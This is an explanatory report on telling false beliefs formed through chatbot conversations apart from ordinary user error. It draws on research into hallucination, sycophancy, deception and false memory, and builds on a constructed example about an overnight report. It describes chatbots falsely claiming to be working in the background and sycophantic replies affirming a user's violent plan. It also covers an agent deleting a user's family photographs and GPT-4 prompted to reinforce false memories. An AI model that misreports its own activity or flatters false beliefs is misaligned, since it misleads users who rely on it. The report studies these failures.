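# Telling false beliefs formed through AI conversation apart from ordinary user error

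## What do ignorance, slips, miscommunication and false belief mean here?

An interaction-induced false belief is a false belief that the user would not hold, or would hold less firmly, if the exchange with the AI chatbot had gone differently. An ordinary user error is a wrong belief or action that the AI did not cause or strengthen. It is explained by ignorance (the user did not know something), a slip (such as misreading an answer), or a miscommunication (the user asked for one thing and the system responded to another).

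False beliefs formed through AI conversation and ordinary user errors call for different remedies. Someone who misread a sentence needs to reread it, while someone who has received the same false assurance several times needs the assurances to stop. Psychology, philosophy and the study of human–computer interaction each cover part of the difference, but none of them has an accepted test for it. Three questions, pieced together from this work, partly help to distinguish the two: where the belief came from, whether repetition strengthened it, and whether the user can still correct it. These questions depend on several terms whose everyday meanings overlap.

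### The overnight report

In a constructed example, a user asks a chatbot at ten in the evening for a report on last year's sales, then closes the laptop and goes to bed. The chatbot works only while it is answering a message. In the morning there is no report. These facts are the same in four versions of the story.

- No view: the user has never learned how chatbots work, has not wondered whether one can carry on after the laptop is shut, and expects nothing in particular of the morning.
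- Misreading: the chatbot's reply was "I can't do that yet". The user glanced at it on the way out of the room, took it for "I haven't done that yet", and concluded that the work was going on.
- Crossed request: the user typed "Get the report going for tomorrow", meaning "draft it now". The output was a timetable for a person writing the report: figures this evening, a draft overnight, revisions at eight. The user took it for a description of what the chatbot would do.
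- Three confirmations: the reply was "I'm working on it and will have it ready by morning". The user asked three more times before bed whether the work was under way, and each time the reply was yes.

Real users describe something close to the three confirmations. TechRadar's *I can't actually keep working on a long manual task like this* complains that ChatGPT kept implying it could work in the background, which it could not do outside its Agent mode. On the product's own user forum, *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does* reports more than a thousand undelivered promises, some of which the user noticed only weeks later. In *ChatGPT can't give me a timeframe properly*, another user was still waiting two days after an estimate of 30 to 45 seconds. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is.

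The belief is also understandable, because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers developers a background mode in which its models keep working on long tasks after the request. Whether "it is working on my report" is true depends on the product and its settings, so the example has to specify a chatbot that can't work in the background.

### Belief and ignorance

Some philosophers take a belief to be a representation stored in the mind. Others, called dispositionalists, take it to be a pattern in what a person does and would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists the dispositions that dispositionalists usually cite: to assent to the statement, to rely on it in making plans, to accept what follows from it, and to be surprised if it turns out false. A user who believes the report is on its way does not write it, may promise it to a colleague for nine o'clock, and is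 surprised to find the folder empty.

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) use a similar definition to classify research on deceptive systems. They say an agent believes a proposition if it acts differently depending on whether the proposition is true or false. They like this definition because an experimenter can test it by changing the inputs and watching the behaviour. The user in bed cannot see whether the chatbot is working, so the test is to give the user new information. If a friend phones at eleven and shows that the chatbot stopped when its last reply ended, and the user then gets up and starts writing, the earlier decision to sleep was based on a belief that the chatbot was still working.

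If the user stays in bed, the result is harder to interpret. Perhaps there was no belief, or perhaps nobody needs the report before Friday. This is a standard objection to defining belief by behaviour, because what people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. A person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they mind getting wet. Some beliefs also have almost no practical consequences, like an American homebody's belief that there is a church in Nice. The usual reply is that the definition holds other things being equal, as many respectable scientific claims do. We don't need to settle the dispute here, since both sides can accept that acting as if something is true is good evidence of believing it.

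As a working definition, a person believes something when they act as if it is true and would act differently if shown that it is false, other things being equal. Some people hear good contrary evidence, reject it and don't change their behaviour, but it would be wrong to conclude that they never held the belief. In those cases we have to rely on the first half of the definition, and look at the plans they make and what they treat as settled.

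Ignorance is the lack of a true belief on a matter. The philosopher Peels defends this definition against the more usual one, that ignorance is the lack of knowledge. On Peels's definition, someone with a false belief is also ignorant, because they lack the true one. All four users are ignorant of the fact that the chatbot has stopped, but only the user with no view is merely ignorant.

The political science paper *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues, 2000) separates people who are informed about a question from the uninformed, who hold no factual belief about it, and the misinformed, who firmly hold a wrong one. Its main evidence came from a telephone survey of 1,160 Illinois residents, in which one group of about 300 took a multiple-choice quiz on six facts about welfare. Depending on the question, between two-thirds and 90% of those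 who answered got it wrong.

A wrong answer alone could not show that someone was misinformed, because people guess. The researchers therefore asked how confident each person was in each answer. They also looked at the direction of the errors, reasoning that guesses would scatter while shared false beliefs would lean one way. The errors did lean one way, mostly overstating the cost and extent of welfare. The same problem arises when someone asks the user with no view, "Was the chatbot working on your report last night?" The user might well say "I suppose so", having formed that opinion only when asked. Asking how sure the user was, and whether the morning's plans depended on it, would help to tell a guess from a belief.

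People also tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with inferences. Kuklinski and colleagues draw on psychological work in which people store these inferences and later cannot tell them from facts they learned. The user with no view might reason that a colleague who takes on a job in the evening usually gets on with it, and that a chatbot will do the same. That belief would be false, but it would not have come from anything the chatbot said.

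### Slips and mistakes

A slip is an action that the person did not intend. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981). In one example, a person sets out for the fish store, which is on nearly the same route as home, and arrives home without fish. Norman excluded errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. These are mistakes, in which the person does what they meant to do but the plan was wrong.

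In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason distinguishes types of error by asking whether the person intended to act, whether the action went as planned and, if it did, whether it achieved what the person wanted. A physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, a failure of memory. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients need an adjusted dose has made a mistake, and so has a physician who applies the wrong formula.

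The misreading begins with a slip. Reason classes misidentified messages as recognition failures and says expectation plays a large part in them. Train drivers, for example, occasionally see a red signal as green because they are used to meeting a green one at that point. Similarly, a user who expects the work to go ahead is more likely to misread "can't" as "haven't". The user then holds a false belief, and going to bed is sensible given that belief. Since an ordinary user error can also involve a false belief, it has to be distinguished from an interaction-induced belief by the source of the belief.

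Reason's scheme classifies errors by comparing intention, action and outcome, which is often what an investigator of slips and accidents wants. The classification does not depend on where a faulty premise came from. Going to bed counts as a mistake whether the user misread something or received three false confirmations, because in both cases the user acted as intended and did not get the report.

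What Norman calls "mode errors" fall between the two. A person makes one by doing something that would be right in a different situation, such as typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands. Norman classes these errors as slips, although they start from a wrong judgement. They are easy to make in chatbots with an agent mode. A user who thinks the mode is on when it is off has a false belief about a setting, and a clear on-screen indicator might be enough to prevent it.

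### Miscommunication

Miscommunication is a failure of user and system to understand what the other meant. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains how two people normally avoid it. They rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, and add to it through a process called grounding. In grounding, the speaker and listener try to reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The paper uses a model from *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), in which every contribution has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other then gives evidence of having understood it.

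A listener may notice nothing, notice that someone spoke, hear the words, or understand what the speaker meant. Speakers cannot see which of these happened, so they look for signs. A fitting reply is one of the best signs of understanding, and a reply that does not fit is a sign that something went wrong. In Clark and Brennan's example, Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him.

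In the crossed request, the user doesn't notice the misunderstanding, because a timetable for tomorrow's report is a fitting reply to both "draft it now" and "help me plan this". The user therefore takes the reply that should have exposed the misunderstanding as a sign of success. (Saying that the chatbot misunderstood need only mean that its output did not fit what the user meant.) People who talk to each other share the work of repairing misunderstandings, and *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) names several habits of human–AI exchanges that hinder this, including overlong replies, a tendency to settle everything in a single turn, and a division of effort that leaves the person to do the aligning.

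Miscommunication can be distinguished from the three confirmations fairly simply by having both sides explain what they meant. "I wanted you to write it" and "that timetable was for you" resolve the crossed request. Explaining would not help after the three confirmations, because the user wanted a draft, the reply addressed that request, and the user understood the reply, but the reply was false.

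### False output and sycophancy

A false output is a false statement produced by an AI system, often called a hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that it requires no intent to deceive, and gives the example of Google's AI Overview presenting as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes output that contradicts the text a user supplied from output that contradicts the model's training data or the world. "I'm working on it" belongs to a narrower class, false statements about the system's own activity, which Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence* calls "hallucination of action". Cossio also reports a formal definition. Let *f*(*s*) be the one correct answer to an input *s*, and *h*(*s*) the model's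 answer; the model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, there is some *s* for which *h*(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*). This definition doesn't involve a reader. It's possible that no one believes a false output, and the users in the misreading and the crossed request formed false beliefs without one.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says, at the expense of accuracy. One false sentence is not enough to establish a tendency. Suppose that before each of the three confirmations the user had asked, "You're still on it, right?" One useful check would be to ask "You've stopped, haven't you?" in an otherwise identical conversation. If the answer is yes again, the replies are agreeing with whatever the question suggests. If the reply is still that the work is under way, it is just as false, but agreement with the user does not explain it. The user ends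 up with the same false belief in both cases, so sycophancy is one of several routes to an interaction-induced false belief.

### Who induces a "user-induced" belief?

The phrase "user-induced false belief" can mean a belief induced in the user, or one that the user helps to induce. The second reading has some merit. Shao describes hallucination as partly a joint product, since vague, under-specified or conflicting prompts make it more likely, and a leading question can draw out the answer it suggests. From here on, this report uses the first sense, a belief induced in the user by the exchange. "Interaction-induced" is a clearer name for it because it leaves open how much each side contributed. A belief counts as interaction-induced if a differently run conversation would not have produced it, even if the user asked leading questions.

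### The dispute over "user error"

Some people hold that users should know the limits of their tools. After experienced users responded to a study of fabricated citations by objecting to the model it tested, the blog post *Hallucination as a User Error* predicted that this view would spread. On this view, a person who gets a false answer should have picked a better model, written a better prompt, or not used a language model for that task. The post compares the error to drilling a hole with a screwdriver. The argument is strongest when the limit is well known, as with invented citations, and the user is a professional. Reason, who is generally critical of blame, accepts that people in hazardous work owe others a duty of care, which includes knowing the situations that provoke error.

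The opposing view treats predictable errors as faults of design. Reason's best evidence for it comes from British studies of trains that passed red signals. A small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases, which suggests that the problem was badly placed signals more than bad drivers. Reason uses the term "error traps" for situations that lead one person after another into error. Medical device standards have replaced "user error" with "use error" so that the term doesn't presume the user is at fault.

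*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI. It sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and concludes that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model. In 38 of the incidents, users could not tell what the system was doing, had done or was about to do. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until about 15 years of family photographs were gone. The overnight report would also fit this category well. The count includes only incidents that reached public databases, so it gives no rate for ordinary use.

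In the overnight report example, the case for blaming the design is stronger than the case for blaming the user. The limit differs between products and even between modes of one product. The easiest way to find out about it is to ask the chatbot, and the user who received three confirmations did ask. "You should have known" is a stronger criticism of the user who misread the reply, because that reply was short and true. But if a hundred users took "yet" to mean that work was in progress, the sensible response would still be to rewrite the sentence.

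Much of this dispute is about who should have prevented the error, but "ordinary user error", as defined above, refers only to its cause. A misreading can therefore be both an ordinary user error and a design fault, and a careless user can still hold an interaction-induced false belief.

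## How have researchers told misled users from mistaken ones?

The published schemes discussed below were built to answer related questions, such as whether a person is ill, where an error entered, or whether a technology deceives people in normal use. None was built to separate false beliefs formed through AI conversation from ordinary user error. Other researchers grade chat transcripts by how severely they distort reality, or build mathematical models of misled users. The overnight report is a useful test of these schemes because one of its four users held no belief, one misread a true reply, one made a request that went astray, and one received three false confirmations.

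### Distorted thinking and ordinary falsehoods

*A tentative top-level ontology of people believing false things due to LLMs*, a post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, proposes two main categories. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) "LLM psychosis" is distorted thinking caused by interactions with a model, and it seems to appear mostly in people with mental health problems or risk factors for them. "Misbeliefs" are ordinary falsehoods that a model has presented as true and that people believe without any distorted thinking.

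The case for the second category is that many people see chatbots as authoritative. They know nothing about machine learning, they know that ChatGPT is a big deal, and they haven't heard that it makes things up. If ChatGPT tells them they have made an important scientific discovery, it's fairly reasonable for them to believe it. Eggsyntax doesn't say how many such people there are, but even a few would show that a chatbot can lead someone who is thinking clearly to be badly wrong.

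The two categories overlap because a misbelief can lead to distorted thinking. For example, a person excited about a supposed breakthrough may sleep too little and develop symptoms of mania, even without a predisposition to it. The post doesn't settle how to divide misbeliefs further, but it suggests beliefs about scientific breakthroughs and about AI consciousness as common types, and false beliefs about oneself as a possible third.

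The three confirmations are a clear case of misbelief. The misreading and the crossed request fall outside the scheme because neither user's false belief appears in the chatbot's replies. The scheme covers only false beliefs "due to LLMs", so anyone using it has to identify the cause first. Knowing the person's mental health is not enough to do this, because someone with psychosis can misread a sentence and a healthy person can pick up a false belief from a chatbot.

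### Where the error enters

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, look for the fault in the model, the user or the interaction between them. They prefer "false output" to "hallucination", which suggests a perception gone wrong, and they distinguish three forms of it:

- Probabilistic drift is on the model's side. Gaps or mismatches in the training data lead to text that is statistically coherent but further and further from the facts.
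- Interpretive illusion is on the user's side. The user takes fluency as a sign of reliability, sometimes when the output has a loose basis in fact.
- False confirmation belongs to the interaction. Fluent output and the user's expectations reinforce each other, and the user takes agreement for evidence.

To see how a model handles a false premise, Rosenbacke and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4 where to find the endangered Atlas Sheep, which does not exist. The answer placed it in the mountains of Morocco and Algeria, put its population at around 10,000 and credited conservation programmes with saving it. The researchers see this as false confirmation because the answer accepted the question's premise. But the answer also drifted from the facts, and anyone who believed it because of its vivid detail about rugged cliffs would be under an interpretive illusion. The three forms therefore look more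 like contributors to one failure than separate kinds. The researchers come close to accepting this when they describe the interpretive illusion, their user-side form, as "co-created". Their test also produced no false belief, because everyone who read the answer knew that the sheep was fictional.

Their other main case does involve a believer, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. In the published conversation, the model produced a claim to be a person, then an expression of fear about being turned off, then expressions of liking and trust, and Lemoine promised to make sure that others treated it well. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this gradual shift "epistemic drift". Their reading is plausible, but it rests on a transcript, which can't show how much Lemoine believed at the start or whether more sceptical replies would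 have made a difference.

The framework works well for the three confirmations, especially if the user asked leading questions, but less well for the misreading. Fluency had nothing to do with that error, so the label "interpretive illusion" doesn't fit, even though it sounds right. The user read "can't" as "haven't", and could have done the same with a clumsy reply.

The philosopher Lucy Osler is also dissatisfied with the word "hallucination", which usually describes AI hallucinating "at us" by producing something false that we may accept. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) focuses more on how people come to hallucinate "with" AI. It draws on distributed cognition, a family of theories in which tools and other people can form part of a person's thinking. In the best-known example, a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps a museum's address in a notebook, which does for him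 what memory does for other people. For Osler, the degree to which a tool becomes part of a person's thinking depends on how much they trust it, how easily they can reach it, how personal it is and how long they keep using it, among other things.

Osler describes two routes to a shared delusion, and in one of them the AI introduces the error. In Osler's example, Otto relies on a chatbot that stores past conversations, and asks it for his favourite places in New York. The list includes an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", and Otto wanders around Manhattan looking for a place he seems to remember. A generated photo of Otto at the museum might give him a vivid memory of having been there.

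On the other route, the AI affirms an error that the user already held. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent the previous weeks talking to "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika, about being a Sith assassin (the Sith are villains in *Star Wars*) and about the plan. It replied that the plan was "very wise" and that he was "very well trained". Clinicians later found that Chail had psychosis, with delusions and auditory hallucinations. Osler thinks Chail used the chatbot as a tool for storing and developing the plan, and also treated it as a companion, whose agreement could make a private fantasy feel like a shared reality.

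These two routes match the two halves of the definition of an interaction-induced false belief. Otto would not have believed in the museum without the chatbot. Chail might have held his delusion less firmly without it, though there is little evidence for this. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often do not act on their delusions, and Osler suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the chatbot's agreement helped lead Chail to act on his. The court record includes the chatbot's replies, but it can't show what Chail would have believed or done without them.

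A chatbot can affirm a user's false belief without producing a false output. Osler imagines asking the chatbot Claude how to recover a large inheritance that one's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. The answer suggests sensible steps, such as talking to the mother and hiring a lawyer, but treats the inheritance as real. A friend of the family might know that there was never any money, but a chatbot usually has only the user's account. Osler therefore doubts that better fact-checking will solve this part of the problem, which seems right for beliefs about people's private lives.

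The distinction between introducing an error and affirming one is more useful than distributed cognition for telling misled users from mistaken ones, and a reader can accept the distinction without accepting the theory of mind behind it. How closely a person and a tool are connected indicates how far an error can spread, but reveals little about where it started. If Otto copies the museum's address into his paper notebook wrongly, the notebook is still as much a part of his memory as before, but the error is an ordinary slip.

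### Deception in normal use

In *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) argues that much deception happens when a technology is working as it should, though we usually think of deception as a lie or a fault. Natale uses "banal deception" to describe deceptive mechanisms built so deeply into a technology that people cannot easily tell the two apart. For example, cinema shows still images in a way that makes us see movement. Voice assistants have human names and voices, and users imagine the rest of the personality. ChatGPT displays its answers word by word, which encourages people to think of it as humanlike.

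Natale's account does not require anyone to intend the deception, partly because outsiders can rarely trace a design feature to anyone's intention. The deception can also benefit the person deceived, as in cinema. Users take an active part by drawing on their own capacity for illusion, although Natale adds that their sense of control is often illusory too.

In their position paper *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) apply the idea to chatbots. Researchers on deceptive design have mostly studied "dark patterns", interface tricks that steer people into choices they did not mean to make. Narwane and colleagues argue that a chatbot can mislead without any visible trick, through friendly, effortless conversation whose effects build up over time. They describe this deception as "co-produced" by the model's training and the user's own projection.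 They want auditors to follow interactions over time because a screenshot would not show the build-up.

This account fits the three confirmations better than a theory that requires someone to lie. The conversation looked normal, and the user reasonably took "I'm working on it" to mean what it would mean from a colleague. The account is much less useful for deciding who holds a false belief. People who enjoy a film know they are watching a screen, and some Replika users become strongly attached to a chatbot while fully aware that it is software. Natale welcomes this blurring and argues that people can believe in a medium and disbelieve it at the same time. But most filmgoers don't act as if the film were real, so under the working definition of belief they have no false belief about it. Banal deception therefore includes much harmless experience as well as the cases that matter here.

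Narwane and colleagues also use *Raine v. OpenAI* as an example. In that case, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship, deepened his dependence on it and discouraged him from seeking help. These allegations are grave, but emotional dependence is a different harm from a false belief and can exist without one, so the example extends the idea beyond false beliefs.

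Telling people that they take part in their own deception can sound like blaming them. Narwane and colleagues accept that it may seem harsh, but reply that users who recognise their contribution can withdraw it. This is a good practical reason to study what users contribute, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because it leaves open whether users were at fault for contributing.

A better reply is that causing a false belief is separate from being to blame for it, as with user error. Someone who gives directions to a burglar they mistake for a delivery driver contributes to the burglary but does nothing wrong. The same is true of the user who prompted three false confirmations by asking. The gap between contribution and blame is even wider for children, and Narwane and colleagues themselves note that children are less able to resist.

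The objection still has some force when applied to remedies. If the main response to co-produced deception is to make users more aware, people who had no say in the design become responsible for preventing it. Narwane and colleagues strongly emphasize awareness and education, although they also call for tools that regulators could use.

### What users notice

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people in the UK and the US about their own experience, recruiting them through the platform Prolific. They interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. All 220 had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had received answers they considered deceptive. The researchers used "deceptive" for any false, inaccurate or misleading information, whether or not there was intent to mislead.

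Participants chose from the researchers' list of types of deceptive answer. The most commonly reported type was oversimplified answers (54%), followed by outdated information (47%), factual inaccuracies (40%), misleading implications (27%) and fabricated stories (16%). Half had encountered such answers while using ChatGPT for research. Only 9% always checked what they read, and 44% checked occasionally. After a deceptive answer, 54% kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

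These are shares of people who remembered a type of answer, not error rates. Narwane and colleagues cite the 54% as evidence that oversimplification is the most frequent deceptive behaviour of language models, but a survey of memories cannot support that claim. An oversimplified answer may also leave a person uninformed without giving them a false belief.

The survey's recruitment was a more serious limitation. It missed people who still believed a false answer, because they could not report it as deceptive. The interviews give some idea of who these people might be. One participant asked for a list of leading figures in marketing and got a mix of real and invented names. Another, a solicitor, was the only interviewee who checked nearly every answer, but still admitted accepting answers on unfamiliar subjects as true. People often turn to a chatbot because they know little about a subject,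 which also makes it harder for them to check the answers.

Zhan and colleagues also asked who was responsible for misleading answers. Half of the participants named ChatGPT's designers, 21% named ChatGPT, and 10% named users. This suggests that "user error" was an unpopular explanation among people who had noticed ChatGPT's misleading answers, but it doesn't establish what caused any particular belief.

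For a study in *Online Information Review*, Liu and Lin interviewed 29 language model engineers and users about what separates an AI hallucination from a conventional error. Engineers regarded hallucinations as normal in a young technology, while users' tolerance depended on the context. The researchers used these differences in tolerance to build an "intention–criterion" framework for separating hallucinations from conventional errors. They also sorted users' responses into total resistance, compromise and concession, and proactive adaptation.

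Liu and Lin count a confident and coherent output as a hallucination if it gets a fact wrong, departs from what the user intended, or doesn't suit the context. By that definition, the timetable in the crossed request is a hallucination, even though it contains no false statement and the problem was a miscommunication. The framework covers outputs and how people receive them. It is little help in understanding users who never notice anything wrong, though they are the most likely to keep a false belief.

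### When the answer is true

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the problem remains even when the answers are accurate. They use "Epistemia" to mean a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A search engine leaves the reader to compare several documents, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer, so the reader feels they know something without having weighed any evidence. The researchers see this missing evaluation as the central harm and falsehoods as secondary.

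They distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. Calling trust excessive assumes that the source could in principle deserve some trust, and in their view a language model cannot, because it has no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. This claim is stronger than their argument needs. People reasonably rely on thermometers, which have no beliefs, and a chatbot that runs its own code and rewrites it after an error message is, in some sense, checking its work.

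Their point about users is more persuasive. If the chatbot in the overnight report had had a background mode, "I'm working on it" would have been true. The user would have gone to bed with a true belief but no more evidence than before, and would have believed a false assurance the next evening just as readily. Epistemia may help explain why users believe false answers, but it can't be used to distinguish a misled user from a correctly informed one, because it describes both.

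### Four recurring criteria

Besides origin, repetition and correctability, these schemes often include a fourth criterion, which is whether the belief is false. The four criteria are not equally important for identifying a false belief caused by AI conversation.

A user counts as misled only if the belief they formed is false, so someone has to check it. Osler's example of an inaccurate answer is a chatbot saying "yes" when asked whether 3,821 is a prime number. But 3,821 is prime, so a user who believed the answer would be right. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao counts as misinformation whatever contradicts the best available evidence. That standard is workable for claims about sheep and museums but harder to apply to AI consciousness, although both eggsyntax and Rosenbacke and colleagues use belief in it as an example of error. A false belief is also not enough to show that a user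 was misled, because a misreading can produce one too.

For a user to count as misled, the belief must be false and must have come from the conversation. The second condition is a matter of degree, because a conversation can create a belief or only strengthen it. Together the two conditions are sufficient, provided there is a rule about which alternative conversations to compare with the actual one. Without that rule, a user who misread a reply would also count as misled, because a plainer reply would have prevented the error.

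Repetition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chatbot to mislead a user. One list that included an invented museum was enough to mislead Otto, and a sceptical user can read the same false claim ten times without believing it. Resistance to correction comes in degrees, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a false belief to have come from a chatbot. A user who drops the belief as soon as a friend phones still got it from the chatbot, and people can cling to false beliefs they formed long before they used a chatbot. The clinical definition of a delusion does require that it persist despite clear contrary evidence, but Osler deliberately uses the word more loosely.

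The table shows what part each criterion plays in each scheme, and the last row applies the criteria to interaction-induced false belief itself.

| Scheme | Falsity | Origin | Repetition | Correctability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eggsyntax: psychosis and misbeliefs | Necessary | Necessary | Not used | Not used |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues: three forms of false output | Necessary in name, looser for interpretive illusion | Used to sort cases into model, user and interaction | Matter of degree, central to false confirmation | Not a test, though disagreement can break the loop |
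| Osler: two routes | Necessary, in the loose sense of lacking a basis in reality | Necessary, by introduction or affirmation | Matter of degree, important when the AI affirms | Not necessary outside the clinical sense |
| Natale: banal deception | Not necessary | In the medium's normal working, with no single conversation required | Not necessary | Matter of degree, as users may half know |
| Narwane and colleagues: co-produced deception | Not necessary | Shared between system and user | Matter of degree, as effects build up | Matter of degree, which awareness may improve |
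| Liu and Lin: intention–criterion | Sufficient in a confident, coherent output, but not necessary | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: Epistemia | Not necessary | Necessary, as a finished answer replaces evaluation | Not used | Weakened, because the user skips evaluation |
| Interaction-induced false belief | Necessary | Necessary, a matter of degree, and sufficient together with falsity | Matter of degree, neither necessary nor sufficient | Matter of degree, neither necessary nor sufficient |

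## When does a false belief come from the conversation?

A false belief comes from a conversation to the extent that the user would be less likely to hold it after a different one. The origin criterion can be written as a difference:

effect = P(*B* | *C*) − P(*B* | *C′*)

Here *B* is the false belief, *C* is the conversation that took place, and *C′* is the alternative against which we measure the chatbot's effect. *C′* could be another conversation, a search engine, or no AI at all. Both probabilities refer to the same user with the same starting point. P can mean how confident one user is, or what share of similar users end up with the belief.

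In a hypothetical example, a user is 30% confident that a supplement cures tinnitus, which it doesn't. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, the user is 70% confident. An accurate assistant would instead have lowered their confidence to 10%, and a search engine that returned mostly sellers' pages would have raised it to 50%.

| Comparison | Confidence after the comparison | Effect of the agreeable chatbot |
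| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 30% | 40 points |
| Accurate assistant | 10% | 60 points |
| Search engine | 50% | 20 points |

All three effects are correct, so a claim that the chatbot raised the belief by 40 points is incomplete without the comparison used. The comparison with no AI shows whether the chatbot left the user worse off. The comparison with an accurate assistant measures how much harm the chatbot's inaccuracy did. The 40-point figure also depends on the user's confidence staying at 30% without the chat, which might not have happened if the user had read about the supplement elsewhere.

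### Choosing a comparison for the overnight report

None of these comparisons works well for telling a misled user from a mistaken one. The user who misread "I can't do that yet" couldn't have misread it without the chatbot, so comparing their case with one where they had no AI makes it look as if the chatbot caused the misreading.

A better, narrower comparison keeps the conversation as it was and changes only the replies that were false or endorsed something false. In the misreading, the reply was true, so there is nothing to change and the effect is zero. The effect is also zero in the crossed request, because the timetable contained no false statement. In the three confirmations, an honest reply would have been something like "I can't work on this once I've answered you", and the user would probably have started writing.

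The proposed rule misses cases in which a chatbot misleads with true statements, for example by listing only the studies in which the supplement seemed to work. The rule should also cover one-sided selections of facts. But then someone has to decide what a fair answer would have included, and a critic could argue that "I can't do that yet" should have come with a warning that nothing would happen overnight.

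### Introducing, strengthening and leaving alone

A chatbot can introduce a false belief, as with Otto's invented museum, where his confidence might go from zero to 70%. It can strengthen a belief the user already had, as in the supplement example. It can also leave a false belief uncorrected. Suppose the user is 30% confident before and after the chat, but an accurate assistant would have lowered that to 10%. The chatbot's effect is zero compared with no AI and 20 points compared with an accurate assistant.

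If we counted every false belief a chatbot failed to correct as one it induced, we would include even errors that the user only hinted at. It seems better to record these cases separately, as missed corrections. A user who asked directly whether a supplement worked and got a false "yes" has a stronger complaint, because an honest answer would have corrected the error.

Comparing a user's confidence before and after a chat can also miss the chatbot's influence. A user might have been about to drop the belief after reading a news article, but kept it because the chatbot reassured them. If their confidence was 30% both before and after the chat, the chatbot would seem to have had no effect. Only a comparison with similar users who had no chat would reveal its influence.

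### Beliefs with more than one cause

The user believed that the chatbot was working after the first of the three confirmations, so removing only the second or only the third would not change the belief. Removing only the first might not have changed it either, because the second would have convinced the user. Each reply looks harmless when tested alone, so the comparison has to change all three together.

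The same problem arises with causes outside the conversation. Suppose a colleague had told the user that the chatbot works overnight. The invented figures below show how likely the user is to believe this claim in each situation.

| | No chat about it | Three confirmations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleague said nothing | 5% | 90% |
| Colleague said it works overnight | 90% | 95% |

The chat adds 85 points without the colleague and 5 with. Each cause was enough by itself, so removing only one makes little difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Reporting both figures avoids the odd conclusion that neither the colleague nor the chatbot misled the user, although someone looking into a real case sees only the bottom right cell. A comparison with an honest chatbot also helps, because it would probably have overruled the colleague by saying "I can't work overnight."

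### False memories

No one can observe what a person would have believed after a different conversation. Experimenters therefore assign people to conversations at random and compare the groups, which gives an average effect.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared four groups of 50 people who had all watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. The first group had no interview. The second filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions asked about a camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot. The fourth got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on the answers and was instructed to reinforce the false ones. When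 a participant accepted that there was a car, for example, the chatbot replied that the answer was correct and that the camera had probably caught the vehicle.

All four groups then answered questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a false memory when someone leaned towards yes on one of the five misleading points. The table gives false memories as a share of those five points.

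| Group | Same day | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the same day, the GPT-4 chatbot's effect was about 26 points compared with no interview, 15 compared with the survey and 10 compared with the scripted chatbot. The scripted chatbot's leading questions were enough to produce 16 of the 26 points, and a human interviewer could have asked them. The other 10 came from the generated comments.

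People who were not interviewed had false memories on 10.8% of the points, compared with 36.4% in the GPT-4 group, so at most 10.8 of those 36.4 percentage points would have been there without the interview. Leaving aside sampling error, at least 70% of the false memories in the GPT-4 group therefore depended on the interview, though we can't tell from these averages which ones did.

A week later, false memories had hardly changed in the GPT-4 group but had nearly doubled in the group with no interview, so the gap between the groups fell from 26 points to 16. The no-interview group had already answered the follow-up questions once, including one about whether a robber had a tattoo, and may have picked up false details from the questions. This illustrates why confidence before a chat is a poor substitute for a control group.

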